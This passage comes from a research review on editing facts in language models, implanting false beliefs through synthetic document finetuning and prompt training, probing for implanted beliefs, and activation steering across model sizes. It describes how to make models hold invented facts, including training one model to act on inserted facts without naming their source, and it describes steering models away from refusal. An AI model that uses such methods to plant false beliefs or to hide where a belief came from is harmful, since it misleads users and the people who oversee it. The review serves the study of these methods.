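Results are much worse when edits accumulate. After ROME had made every edit in the ZsRE set, one fact at a time, efficacy was 0.5 per cent in Llama 2 13B and 0.1 per cent in Qwen3-14B.

Researchers first saw this sudden change in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J as the number of edits increased. Earlier tests did not show how steeply ROME's efficacy declines between ten and a hundred edits, but Ren and colleagues measured it at more points in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

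| Successive edits | ROME (per cent) | MEMIT (per cent) | AlphaEdit (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 83 |
| 10 | 73 | 74 | 83 |
| 20 | 43 | 73 | 83 |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 83 |
| 200 | 0 | 73 | 84 |
| 500 | 2 | 71 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

ROME's efficacy falls from 73 per cent to almost zero between 10 and 50 edits. MEMIT's stays above 70 per cent for 500 edits, then falls to zero by 1,000 with little warning.

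The models did stop working, although an all-or-nothing score can exaggerate how sudden a change is. MEMIT's scores for rewordings, unrelated questions and questions that depend on the edited fact all fell to zero as well. When Ren and colleagues made successive ROME edits to the DeepSeek model, its average on five sets of maths problems fell from 53.5 per cent to 50.7 after ten edits and to zero after 100. Li and colleagues made 10,000 successive edits to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL models, which then answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

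It isn't known whether larger models can take more edits before collapsing under these conditions. For the models with 13 and 14 billion parameters, Ren and colleagues report results only for single edits and the full series, so the models could have collapsed at any point in between. The Pythia results suggest that ROME's damage builds up more slowly in larger models, at least up to 12 billion parameters.

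### What causes the collapse

Gupta and colleagues traced some of ROME's collapses in the older models to irregularities in its code. The same irregularities may have contributed to ROME's failures in newer models, but they do not explain MEMIT's collapse.

Ren and colleagues propose one based on the geometry of a model's internal vectors. These vectors vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The same shift is therefore much larger, relative to what is normal, along a weak direction. They define the relative change along direction k as

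R_k = |c_k| / (σ_k/√n)

Here c_k is the shift that the edit causes along the direction, and σ_k/√n is the typical size of the vectors' component along it, measured over n inputs before the edit.

Suppose the typical size is 10 along a strong direction and 0.01 along a weak one. An edit that shifts a vector by 0.02 along both gives R_k = 0.002 for the strong direction and 2 for the weak one. If 100 edits shift the vector the same way, the values grow to 0.2 and 200. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any they processed in training.

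Ren and colleagues found that efficacy fell as the typical R_k rose over a series of edits with ROME (rank correlation −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the distortion and the failures both increase with the number of edits, so the strong correlations could appear even if something else caused the collapse.

In most of the layers Ren and colleagues examined in Llama 3.1 8B, a single ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit pushed R_k above 1 in more than 99.9 per cent of directions, yet the model still worked. In the earliest of these layers, the average R_k was 339 for all three methods, although ROME fails by 50 edits and AlphaEdit survives 1,000. The size of R_k after one edit therefore doesn't predict which method will collapse, which is a difficulty for their account. They call the account a hypothesis that further work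 could falsify.

When a model breaks depends on the editing procedure as well as the number of facts. MEMIT could insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, but it collapsed by 1,000 successive edits in Llama 3.1 8B. Localised finetuning stored 100,000 facts in a 72-billion-parameter model because it repeatedly trained on all of them.

Results also vary between models of similar size. With AlphaEdit and 3,000 facts from ZsRE, Yang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 64.5 per cent in Llama 3 8B, 3.3 per cent in Mistral 7B and 2.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. In tests by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit's efficacy over the full ZsRE series fell to zero in Llama 2 7B but only to 28.1 per cent in Llama 2 13B. This difference may not be due to scale, because the method is also sensitive to its settings. In Llama 3.1 8B, making one penalty term ten times stronger raised efficacy after the full series from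 37.2 to 66.7 per cent, but lowered the efficacy of single edits from 86.6 to 65.0 per cent.

### Which GPT-J findings held

ROME can still insert a single fact in models with 13 and 14 billion parameters, though less reliably than the GPT-J scores suggested. This evidence on ROME and MEMIT stops at GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. The successful edits at 72 billion parameters used finetuning, so they support the broader claim that researchers can change facts through a few weights, but not ROME's particular formula.

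RLEdit and UltraEdit lost most of their efficacy when Yang and colleagues reused the layer numbers from a smaller model, but recovered much of it when the edited layers were at the same relative depth as in the smaller model. Finetuning was much less sensitive to the choice of layers.

In Llama 3 8B with 3,000 facts from ZsRE, efficacy was 99.0 per cent for localised finetuning, 64.5 for AlphaEdit and 26.2 for MEMIT. This reversal in the ranking of methods came from a better way of finetuning, not from model size. Llama 3 8B is close to GPT-J in size, so the same reversal might well appear in GPT-J.

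Of the GPT-J results, the failures held most clearly in larger models. Edits in GPT-J rarely carried over to questions that depend on the edited fact, and the same was true of the larger models that Ren and colleagues tested. On questions involving aliases, reversed relations and further reasoning, Llama 2 13B scored 4.7 per cent before editing and 7.7 per cent after a single ROME edit, while Qwen3-14B went from 1.8 to 5.5 per cent. Both models did far better when Ren and colleagues instead retrieved the new fact and put it in the prompt, with Llama 2 13B scoring 47.8 per cent and Qwen3-14B 34.7 per cent. Both models also collapsed under successive ROME edits.

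For models larger than GPT-J, the evidence on how facts are stored comes only from models of seven or eight billion parameters. Hase and colleagues found that ROME edits worked at nearly every layer of GPT-J, and Yang and colleagues found much the same with finetuning in three newer models. Yang and colleagues trained each layer separately, including 160 combinations of layer and component in Llama 3 8B, and nearly every choice gave almost perfect efficacy. Successful edits therefore remain a poor guide to where a model stores a fact. Generalisation varied between layers much more than efficacy did, and was highest in early layers, around 3 to 8.

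## Whether large models treat an implanted fact as known

An edited model can state a new fact without relying on it. For example, the DeepSeek model that Ren and colleagues edited gave the new answer and then reasoned to a different one. An efficacy test that checked only the first answer would have counted the edit as a success.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. "Belief" here is shorthand for patterns in a model's answers and internal states. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-J.

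### Three tests of belief depth

One of their false facts is that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when real recipes usually give 350°F.

The first test, generality, measures whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake fact, the researchers asked the model for code for a smart oven, advice on heat safety in commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Hotter ovens would wear out sooner, so the estimate should change if the model uses the fact.

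Robustness measures whether the model still treats the implanted fact as true when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

The last test looks at internal representation. A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal vector h at the end of a statement and calculates

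probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The researchers fitted the probe's parameters, w and b, using 200 general-knowledge questions with known answers, then applied the probe to the implanted fact. The fact passes if the probe labels the implanted statement true and the original statement false.

For the first two tests, another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one. Slocum and colleagues excluded ambiguous answers from the score, which can make a belief look firmer than it is. If 60 answers out of 100 fitted the false account, 10 fitted the true one and 30 were ambiguous, the score would be 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent.

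### Four grades of fact and three methods

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Conflict with what the model learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | None | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Contradicts reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
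| Subtle | Contradicts technical knowledge but looks plausible | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | Contradicts basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Success in the first grade means little, because the unedited model often already favoured these false facts. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false versions, in which those events never happened, seemed more likely.

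They described each fact in several paragraphs about a world where it is true, including its causes and consequences. This partly answers the complaint that an edit such as moving the Eiffel Tower doesn't specify what else should change.

They then compared three methods. For prompting, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which avoids changing the outputs for keys already in use. AlphaEdit requires short statements with a subject and an object, so they split each description into many of these.

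The third method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF). For each fact, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents that take it for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. These came to about 20 million tokens and cost around $80. The researchers then finetuned the target model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### Results on Llama 3.3 70B

| Test | Persuasive prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
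|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Mostly succeeds, weaker on egregious facts | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds, weaker on egregious facts |
| Resistance to challenge | Often gives way | Fails | Mostly holds, weaker on egregious facts |
| Truth probe | Mostly passes, except on egregious facts | Does poorly | Mostly passes, except on egregious facts |

The SDF model applied the 450°F figure in related tasks. A second false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a master's degree in finance should require psychology courses, the prompted model and the SDF model recommended them and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments for both sides without mentioning the research.

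The models also estimated the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the AlphaEdit model $23.4 million. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect and the AlphaEdit model did not, but their totals were almost the same. This compares only one answer from each model, but it suggests that a changed result is stronger evidence that a model uses a fact than a mention of the fact.

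Prompting and SDF differed more clearly when the models were challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, and the implanted false fact was that they passed it. When the researchers told each model that it had learned something false and should rely on common sense, only the SDF model still said the amendment had passed. When they asked each model to find the error in a passage about the vote, the SDF model quibbled over a detail and repeated the false result, while the prompted model corrected the result. In a longer argument, the prompted model conceded that its account was inconsistent, though it never said the amendment had failed.

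Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) was less reliable at implanting egregiously false claims. A model trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

AlphaEdit failed here, although it scored over 98 per cent on direct questions in Llama 3 8B. Model size may not be the reason, since the facts here were also much more complex. AlphaEdit often implanted one part of a description without the rest. Slocum and colleagues explain that the internal vector at the end of a phrase also reflects the words before it, so a long phrase gives a noisy key, while a short one loses its connection to the other statements. That problem could arise just as easily in GPT-J, and Slocum and colleagues did not run the same comparison on a smaller model. SDF also used far more text, but giving AlphaEdit many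 more rewordings of each statement did not consistently improve its results.

### Why SDF reaches further, and its side effects

The variety of the documents seems to matter more than their number alone. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to write them. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks. Varied documents connect the fact to many subjects and situations, whereas ROME ties a new value to one key.

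Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The researchers tested no number in between, so the change could have been sudden or gradual.

SDF's success also depended on the probability the unedited model gave to the false answer. On most measures, this probability explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts. That fits the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which new evidence has to overcome a prior, although they tested it on examples in a prompt rather than on training documents.

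SDF can also produce something like the "loud facts" seen with ROME. After training on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, a model might bring up Relyvrio when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting each document with a fixed marker that the model never learned to produce. Even so, the final models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

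### What the truth probes detect

Prompted facts passed the ordinary truth probe about as often as SDF facts did, but the model abandoned them much more easily under pressure. Passing the probe therefore isn't enough to show that a belief is stable.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction in the model's internal vectors that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They used Llama 3.1 8B because they had to implant many facts at once. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, included 20 more that they did not implant, and tested each fact with a probe trained on the other 59. The probes detected most of the false facts, whichever method had implanted them, but missed all the SDF facts dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five facts about recent events before it.

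A probe's ability to detect implanted facts does not prove that the model disbelieves them, because the researchers found that such a probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web text does, which may have helped the probe detect the false facts. The experiment covers only an eight-billion-parameter model, so it is not known whether the same facts would escape detection in the 70-billion-parameter one.

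### Longer reasoning and contrary evidence

Longer reasoning might expose conflicts between an implanted fact and other things a model learned. To test this, Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They prompted it to look for contradictions and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, including asking for up to 30 steps and forcing it to use a set number of tokens.

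None of the four consistently weakened the belief. In one answer about cakes, the model described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F. It switched between the true and false accounts partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. It usually switched to the true account when the implanted fact was egregious and to the false one when the fact was more plausible.

By contrast, the DeepSeek model's reasoning could undo a ROME edit, but the models, facts and editing methods all differed. Slocum and colleagues tested at most about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. They also suggest that reasoning models have had little training in questioning what they already accept, though this could change.

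Contrary evidence weakened belief in implanted facts much more than reasoning did. In one experiment, the SDF models' belief fell substantially when the researchers added to the conversation a fictional web search that returned the true account. The same kind of search result also made the unedited model accept falsehoods that contradicted what it had learned. This effect was about as large for most grades of fact, so by this measure implanted facts were roughly as vulnerable as genuine ones.

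### Belief depth across model sizes

Slocum and colleagues repeated synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with six facts on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On open questions about the fact, belief stayed roughly flat as model size increased, partly because it was already near its maximum. Larger models chose the false fact more often on two harder tests. In one, they chose between two answers, and in the other, they read full descriptions of the true and false accounts and decided which was correct.

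Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from limited finetuning data, although one might have expected them to resist implanted facts more because they tend to have learned the original facts better.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Outsiders can usually only prompt models whose weights are closed, but OpenAI lets customers finetune some of its closed models through a service. The service doesn't accept plain documents, so they used synthetic conversations. Belief was strongest in the largest model of the series.

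SDF has therefore worked across a wider range of model sizes than ROME or MEMIT, and without a search for the right layer. But the researchers developed their procedure on Llama 3 70B, which also had the highest scores. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 without reasoning scored about 20 points lower on the two harder tests. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The comparison covers only SDF, so it doesn't show how results from AlphaEdit or prompting would change with size.

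### Editing by prompt alone

IKE, the editing method that Zheng and colleagues introduced in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023), should work better in larger models. It writes the edit into the prompt, and larger models are generally better at using the text in a prompt, as the tests with reversed labels suggested.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that large models treat an implanted fact as known. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model used a new fact in the prompt better than the much smaller LLaMA did, but on only one of three sets of facts.

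Success also depends on how the prompt presents the fact. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best of Claude's 20 prompts worked better than a series of example conversations, which worked better than pasting in the full description. In related tests, system prompts influenced the model's answers least, and fictional web pages returned by a search influenced them most. Someone who compared two model sizes using only one prompt could easily mistake these effects for an effect of size.

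An edit written in the prompt may also be easier to undo when the model is better at using prompts. If the prompt tells the model to answer from common sense, the model may follow that instruction instead of the edit. Larger models could then score higher on efficacy and related tasks without becoming more robust. No experiment has yet measured this kind of robustness across a range of model sizes.

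### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed between two markers in its system prompt.

Each training example contains a fact between the markers, followed by a document that takes the fact for granted. The model learns to predict only the document. Training covers hundreds or thousands of facts, along with ordinary questions that teach the model to ignore an irrelevant fact. The researchers then insert a fact the model has never seen and talk to the model as they would to any chatbot.

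The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the model's reasoning. In one test, 30 per cent of the original Qwen3-8B's answers acted on the inserted fact, but only 8 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

On simple questions about unseen facts, belief rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. A straight line through the last two values adds about 0.105 for every tenfold increase:

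belief = 0.65 + 0.105 × log10(number of training facts / 100)

The line would pass 1 at a little over 200,000 facts, so the rise has to flatten at some point. Sutradhar and Roger found a roughly steady increase on this scale between 100 and 10,000 facts, with no jump. But almost three-quarters of the total gain came before their first measurement, at 100 facts, and a jump could have happened in that range. In a separate test with 40 training facts and a simpler mixture of data, the rate without citing was 0.28, which is weak evidence of a more gradual start. The number of documents also grew with the number of facts, so some of the later gain may come from longer training.

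The unseen facts in the main test came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and rose to 0.6 after 4,000.

These beliefs were weaker than those from SDF when a user objected. After two rebuttals, the trained model still asserted the false fact in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Further training with reinforcement learning raised this to 55 per cent, which was still lower than with SDF.

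That further training complicates the results because it rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming the prompt as its source, which is the behaviour Sutradhar and Roger used to measure belief. They acknowledge that the model may only have learned not to mention the source.

For this reason they also examined the model's internal states with a Jacobian lens, which converts an internal vector into the words it would push the model towards. They applied the lens just after the model had read the inserted fact and counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false" or "mistaken".

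| Model and fact | Average count of falsity words |
|---|---|
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| SDF model, the false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model, other false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-trained model, true fact | 0.010 |
| Prompt-trained model, false fact | 0.013 |

The low count in the last row was measured before any reinforcement learning. It suggests that the model does not register the fact as false, but the training may also have weakened this signal. For false statements in the system prompt without the markers, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. In the prompt-trained model, the count for a fact did not predict whether the model would defend it.

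The new method did less damage than SDF to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether made-up things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real or fictional. The average probability of answering "real" was 0.008 for the original model, 0.116 for the prompt-trained model and 0.343 for the SDF models. Ordinary specificity tests might miss this damage because they check known facts about neighbouring subjects.

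The result did not transfer well to Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model Sutradhar and Roger tried. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the model acted on the inserted fact about 90 per cent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt no more than 20 per cent of the time. Qwen3.6-27B belongs to a newer generation than Qwen3-8B, so size may not be the cause. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because such models have stronger priors and are more likely to detect a conflict. SDF showed no such trend with size, but an SDF model has no inserted fact in its prompt to cite.

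### Whether models have beliefs to edit

All these methods assume that a model has something stable to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. A language model learns from text by many authors, so it may simulate different speakers in different contexts instead of holding one set of beliefs. A one-sentence edit doesn't specify which speaker's beliefs should change. Alternatively, a model might be more like a database, in which case the people who built it are responsible for any inconsistency.

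Hase and colleagues also doubt that editing resembles how a reasoner revises a belief. Editing raises the probability of one answer through a few training steps. This is close to ordinary next-token prediction, which may never have taught the model to work out what else should change. They see some reason for optimism in evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources.

Another difficulty is that a model can express confidence in two ways. It can give "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 0.8 as the name of Beyoncé's latest album, or give a probability of 1 to a sentence saying that the model is 80 per cent sure the album is "Cowboy Carter". An edit that raises the first probability to 0.95 may not change the confidence the model states.

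One objection is that an implanted fact may belong to only one speaker the model simulates. Measuring belief depth partly tests this, because such a fact should disappear when the context changes. Facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) often persisted in code, estimates and arguments. They also appeared in answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the training documents were in English. For plausible facts, this is good evidence of something stable enough to edit.

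Other results from Slocum and colleagues fit the idea of simulated speakers better. Labelling the training documents as false hardly weakened the model's belief, except for egregious facts. But when the researchers trained it on conversations with instructions to pretend the fact was true, the belief vanished once they removed the instructions. The model seems to have learned the fact as part of a role. The SDF model's treatment of the inverse cube law also depended on context, since it used the law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text.

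The tests are less informative about how a model revises beliefs or how confident it is. They sort each answer into the true or false account, so a model that is barely persuaded can score the same as one that is certain. They also give the model a detailed description of the false world, while the usual editing benchmarks supply one sentence and require the model to infer the rest. Hase and colleagues tested models on that harder task, training them from scratch on artificial facts so they could calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude. After an edit, the models' probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the correct ones.

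## Steering activations in small and large models

Few researchers have made the same weight edits in small and large models, partly because of the compute required. Activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while the model runs, takes much less compute, because researchers can make the vector using only the model's internal states on a set of short prompts. Several groups have therefore steered models of different sizes from the same family.

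Steering and editing both change a model's internals, and researchers judge both by the model's responses, so both raise the question of whether results from small models hold for larger ones. But steering usually changes a general tendency, such as how readily a model refuses requests, rather than a single fact, so its results are only indirect evidence about weight edits.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

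Suppose a researcher wants to make a model refuse more often. One prompt asks for help with stealing money and offers two answers, (A) to decline and (B) to give tips. The researcher runs the model once with "(A)" at the end and once with "(B)", and records the internal vector at the last token in a chosen layer. After doing this for n questions, the researcher averages the differences:

v = (1/n) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

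Here h⁺ is the vector with the refusal and h⁻ is the vector with the other answer. Steering replaces the internal vector h in that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from refusing.

In an invented example with two dimensions, three questions give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1.5) and (2, 0.5). Their average is (2, 0), because the second numbers reflect the individual questions and cancel out. Adding α times this average to an internal vector of (5, 3) gives (7, 3) when α = 1 and (11, 3) when α = 3.

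Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what α should do in a simplified, perfectly trained language model. As α rises, the probability of words that belong to the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. The model's loss rises too. For small α, the increase is approximately

increase in loss = ½ × V × α²

where V measures how unevenly the vector favours some of the model's likely next words over others. V can't be negative, so steering in either direction does some damage, and doubling a small α roughly quadruples it.

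At very large strengths, a real model's output no longer depends on the prompt. The model rescales its final vector to a standard length, and when αv is much longer than the rest of the sum, the rescaled vector depends almost entirely on v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed these patterns in eleven models with a few million to several billion parameters, although the S-shaped curve sometimes broke down when a steered model began to produce mostly punctuation.

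Each model therefore has a range of useful steering strengths, and the result of comparing two model sizes depends on where the chosen strength falls in each model's range.

### Llama 2 at three sizes

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered one layer at a time and took the largest change in the model's tendency to refuse. This peak effect fell as the models grew, and they fitted a curve to it:

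peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest.

The formula has three free parameters and Ali and colleagues fitted it to three models, so no data are left to test it. A curve of this kind can pass through almost any three points that keep falling. It also gives odd results outside the range of the data. If the effect is a change in probability, as their description suggests, the curve gives impossible values above 1 for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters. Above about 20 billion parameters it is practically flat, so it predicts almost the same effect in a model with a trillion parameters as in one with 70 billion.

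Nearly all of the fall comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the next fivefold increase in size adds very little. Size may have an effect that levels off, or the smallest model may be unusually easy to steer. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it, but they did not test this.

### Llama 3 over a range of strengths

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) found no such loss in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, a later paper that shares an author with the Llama 2 study. They steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters towards personality traits, a political leaning and safety-related tendencies such as seeking power. They varied the steering strength from −10 to +10 and counted how often the model chose the answer that matched the trait.

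On average across the traits, steering had the intended effect at strengths between 0 and +2 in the smaller model and between 0 and +6 in the larger one. Both models reached the same peak. Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally stretched version of the smaller model's.

Hao and colleagues also report that the larger model's text stayed coherent at steering strengths that badly damaged the smaller model's. This evidence has some weaknesses. A Llama 3 70B model scored the coherence of all the answers, including those from the steered 70B model, and they did not check its scores against human ratings. The answers also came from a set of realistic questions on which the vectors had no clear effect on behaviour in either model.

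On the exam benchmark MMLU, steering harmed the larger model more. At a strength of +2, with vectors made from 89 examples, the smaller model's score rose by 3.7 per cent and the larger model's fell by 8.4 per cent. With vectors made from a single example, the smaller model's score fell by 30.7 per cent and the larger model's by 60.0 per cent. A strength of +2 is at the edge of the smaller model's useful range and well inside the larger one's, so the larger model should have been harmed less. Its greater resistance to damage therefore seems to apply to the coherence of its text but not to its exam performance.

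### Whether fixed strength explains the disagreement

Ali and colleagues did not vary the steering strength, and they list scaling up the vector as future work. If larger models need stronger steering, a fixed strength would make them look harder to steer.

In a hypothetical pair of models, the effect of steering the smaller one at strength α is 0.2 × α(2 − α), which peaks at α = 1. The larger model has the same curve stretched threefold.

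| Strength α | Effect in the smaller model | Effect in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 3 | below 0 | 0.20 |

A researcher who tested only α = 1 would conclude that the effect nearly halves as the model gets larger, while one who tested only α = 2 would conclude that steering works only in the larger model and might call the effect emergent.

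This could account for much of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different generations of Llama and different target behaviours. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the dataset used to build a vector often explains its success better than the model does. If the stretch kept growing with size, there should also be a further drop between 13 and 70 billion parameters in Llama 2, but Ali and colleagues found almost none. Repeating their test at several strengths would show how much of the trend remains.

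The number α also has no fixed meaning across models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, proposes a relative strength instead:

η = |α| × (length of the steering vector) / (typical length of the internal vectors in that layer)

Suppose the steering vector has length 4 in two models, but the internal vectors typically have length 20 in the smaller model and 60 in the larger. With α = 1, η is 0.2 in the smaller model and 0.07 in the larger, so the larger model would need α = 3 to receive the same relative push. Hao and colleagues suggest investigating the ratio η in future work. Papers also differ in how they scale the vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps each vector's original length, while *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes normalising vectors as typical.

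For each behaviour, Raj also picks the strength with the largest effect among those that keep the estimated drop in score on each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, within a set limit. He then tests that choice on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7 per cent with a limit of three points and 76.8 per cent with five. Almost all of the difference came from the benchmarks, since the effects on behaviour were similar on new questions (rank correlation 0.945).

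A fair comparison of model sizes could use the same approach and measure how much each model's behaviour changes for a given loss of ability. Raj tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

The layer needs adjusting as well. In tests by Hao and colleagues, the best layer was 15 of 32 in the smaller model and 29 of 80 in the larger one. These layers are closer in relative depth (47 and 36 per cent) than in number. Similarly, RLEdit and UltraEdit did better when researchers kept the edited layers at the same relative depth. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* describes a way to reuse the steering vector itself, by learning a linear map from a small model's internal vectors to those of a larger model in the same family. Learning the map requires internal vectors from both models, so outsiders could not use this method on a closed frontier model.

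### A truthfulness method that needed examples in the prompt

The way researchers score steering can also make it seem to fail in larger models. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) steered the first LLaMA models towards true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their method uses a probe to estimate how truthful the model's internal state is, and steers more strongly when the estimate is low.

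With half of the questions as training data, the method raised the seven-billion-parameter model's main score, which requires answers to be both true and informative, from 23.1 to 42.3 per cent. The method did not work well on larger models because they more often replied that they had no comment, which is not false but is uninformative.

Adding worked examples to the prompt restored the benefit. The table gives percentage scores with the examples alone and with steering added.

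| LLaMA model | True answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 43.2 → 54.2 | 39.5 → 46.6 |
| 13 billion | 51.3 → 67.0 | 43.4 → 46.0 |
| 33 billion | 52.0 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 49.6 |
| 65 billion | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 |

Steering raised the score for true answers slightly more in the largest model than in the smallest (14.2 points against 11.0), but it raised the combined score by only 1.6 points in the largest, against 7.1 in the smallest. This seems to be because steering also made the larger models less informative. Dividing the combined score by the score for true answers implies that the share of informative answers in the largest model fell from about 84 to 70 per cent.

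The prompt also mattered, because without worked examples the method would have seemed not to transfer to models with more than seven billion parameters. Bigelow and colleagues' formula also combines the effects of examples and steering, although they fitted it to a different kind of task.

### Newer models up to 70 billion parameters

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, changed at most 100 individual numbers in a model's internal state instead of a whole vector. They looked for numbers that were consistently higher or lower with a correct answer than with a wrong one, then scaled those numbers up or down while the model ran.

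The steering method was tested on several newer models, including a version of Llama 3.3 70B compressed to four bits per weight and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about three billion parameters per token. The table shows accuracy on three commonsense tests before and after steering. For the smaller models, it shows results for the variant that acts on feedforward blocks.

| Model | BoolQ (per cent) | COPA (per cent) | WinoGrande (per cent) |
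|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.57 → 83.79 | 83.80 → 86.00 | 57.77 → 61.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.54 → 90.67 | 98.60 → 99.20 | 78.14 → 79.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.43 → 88.20 | 89.00 → 90.80 | 63.61 → 67.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 86.82 → 88.69 | 93.40 → 97.80 | 65.98 → 67.17 |

Steering produced an average gain of 2.4 points in the smaller Llama model and 1.2 in the larger. The gain in the Qwen models was instead slightly greater in the larger one, at 2.5 points compared with 2.1. The larger Llama model had less room to improve, and on BoolQ steering removed about 11 per cent of its errors, compared with 7 per cent of the smaller Llama model's.

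In these results, the gains from steering do not consistently shrink as models get larger, but at 70 billion parameters they are small enough to need a control. On Gemma 2 9B, steering randomly chosen numbers raised average accuracy over five tests by 0.9 points, compared with 5.8 points for the full method. A gain of 1.2 points in the 70-billion-parameter model is not much larger than the gain from random steering in Gemma, although the models and tests differ.

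### Recovery in the middle of an answer

If larger models corrected for steering while writing, a vector that worked in a small model might have less effect in a large one. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues looked for this correction in five models with 2 to 70 billion parameters (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). They asked the models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break internal vectors down into many features, often with a recognisable topic.

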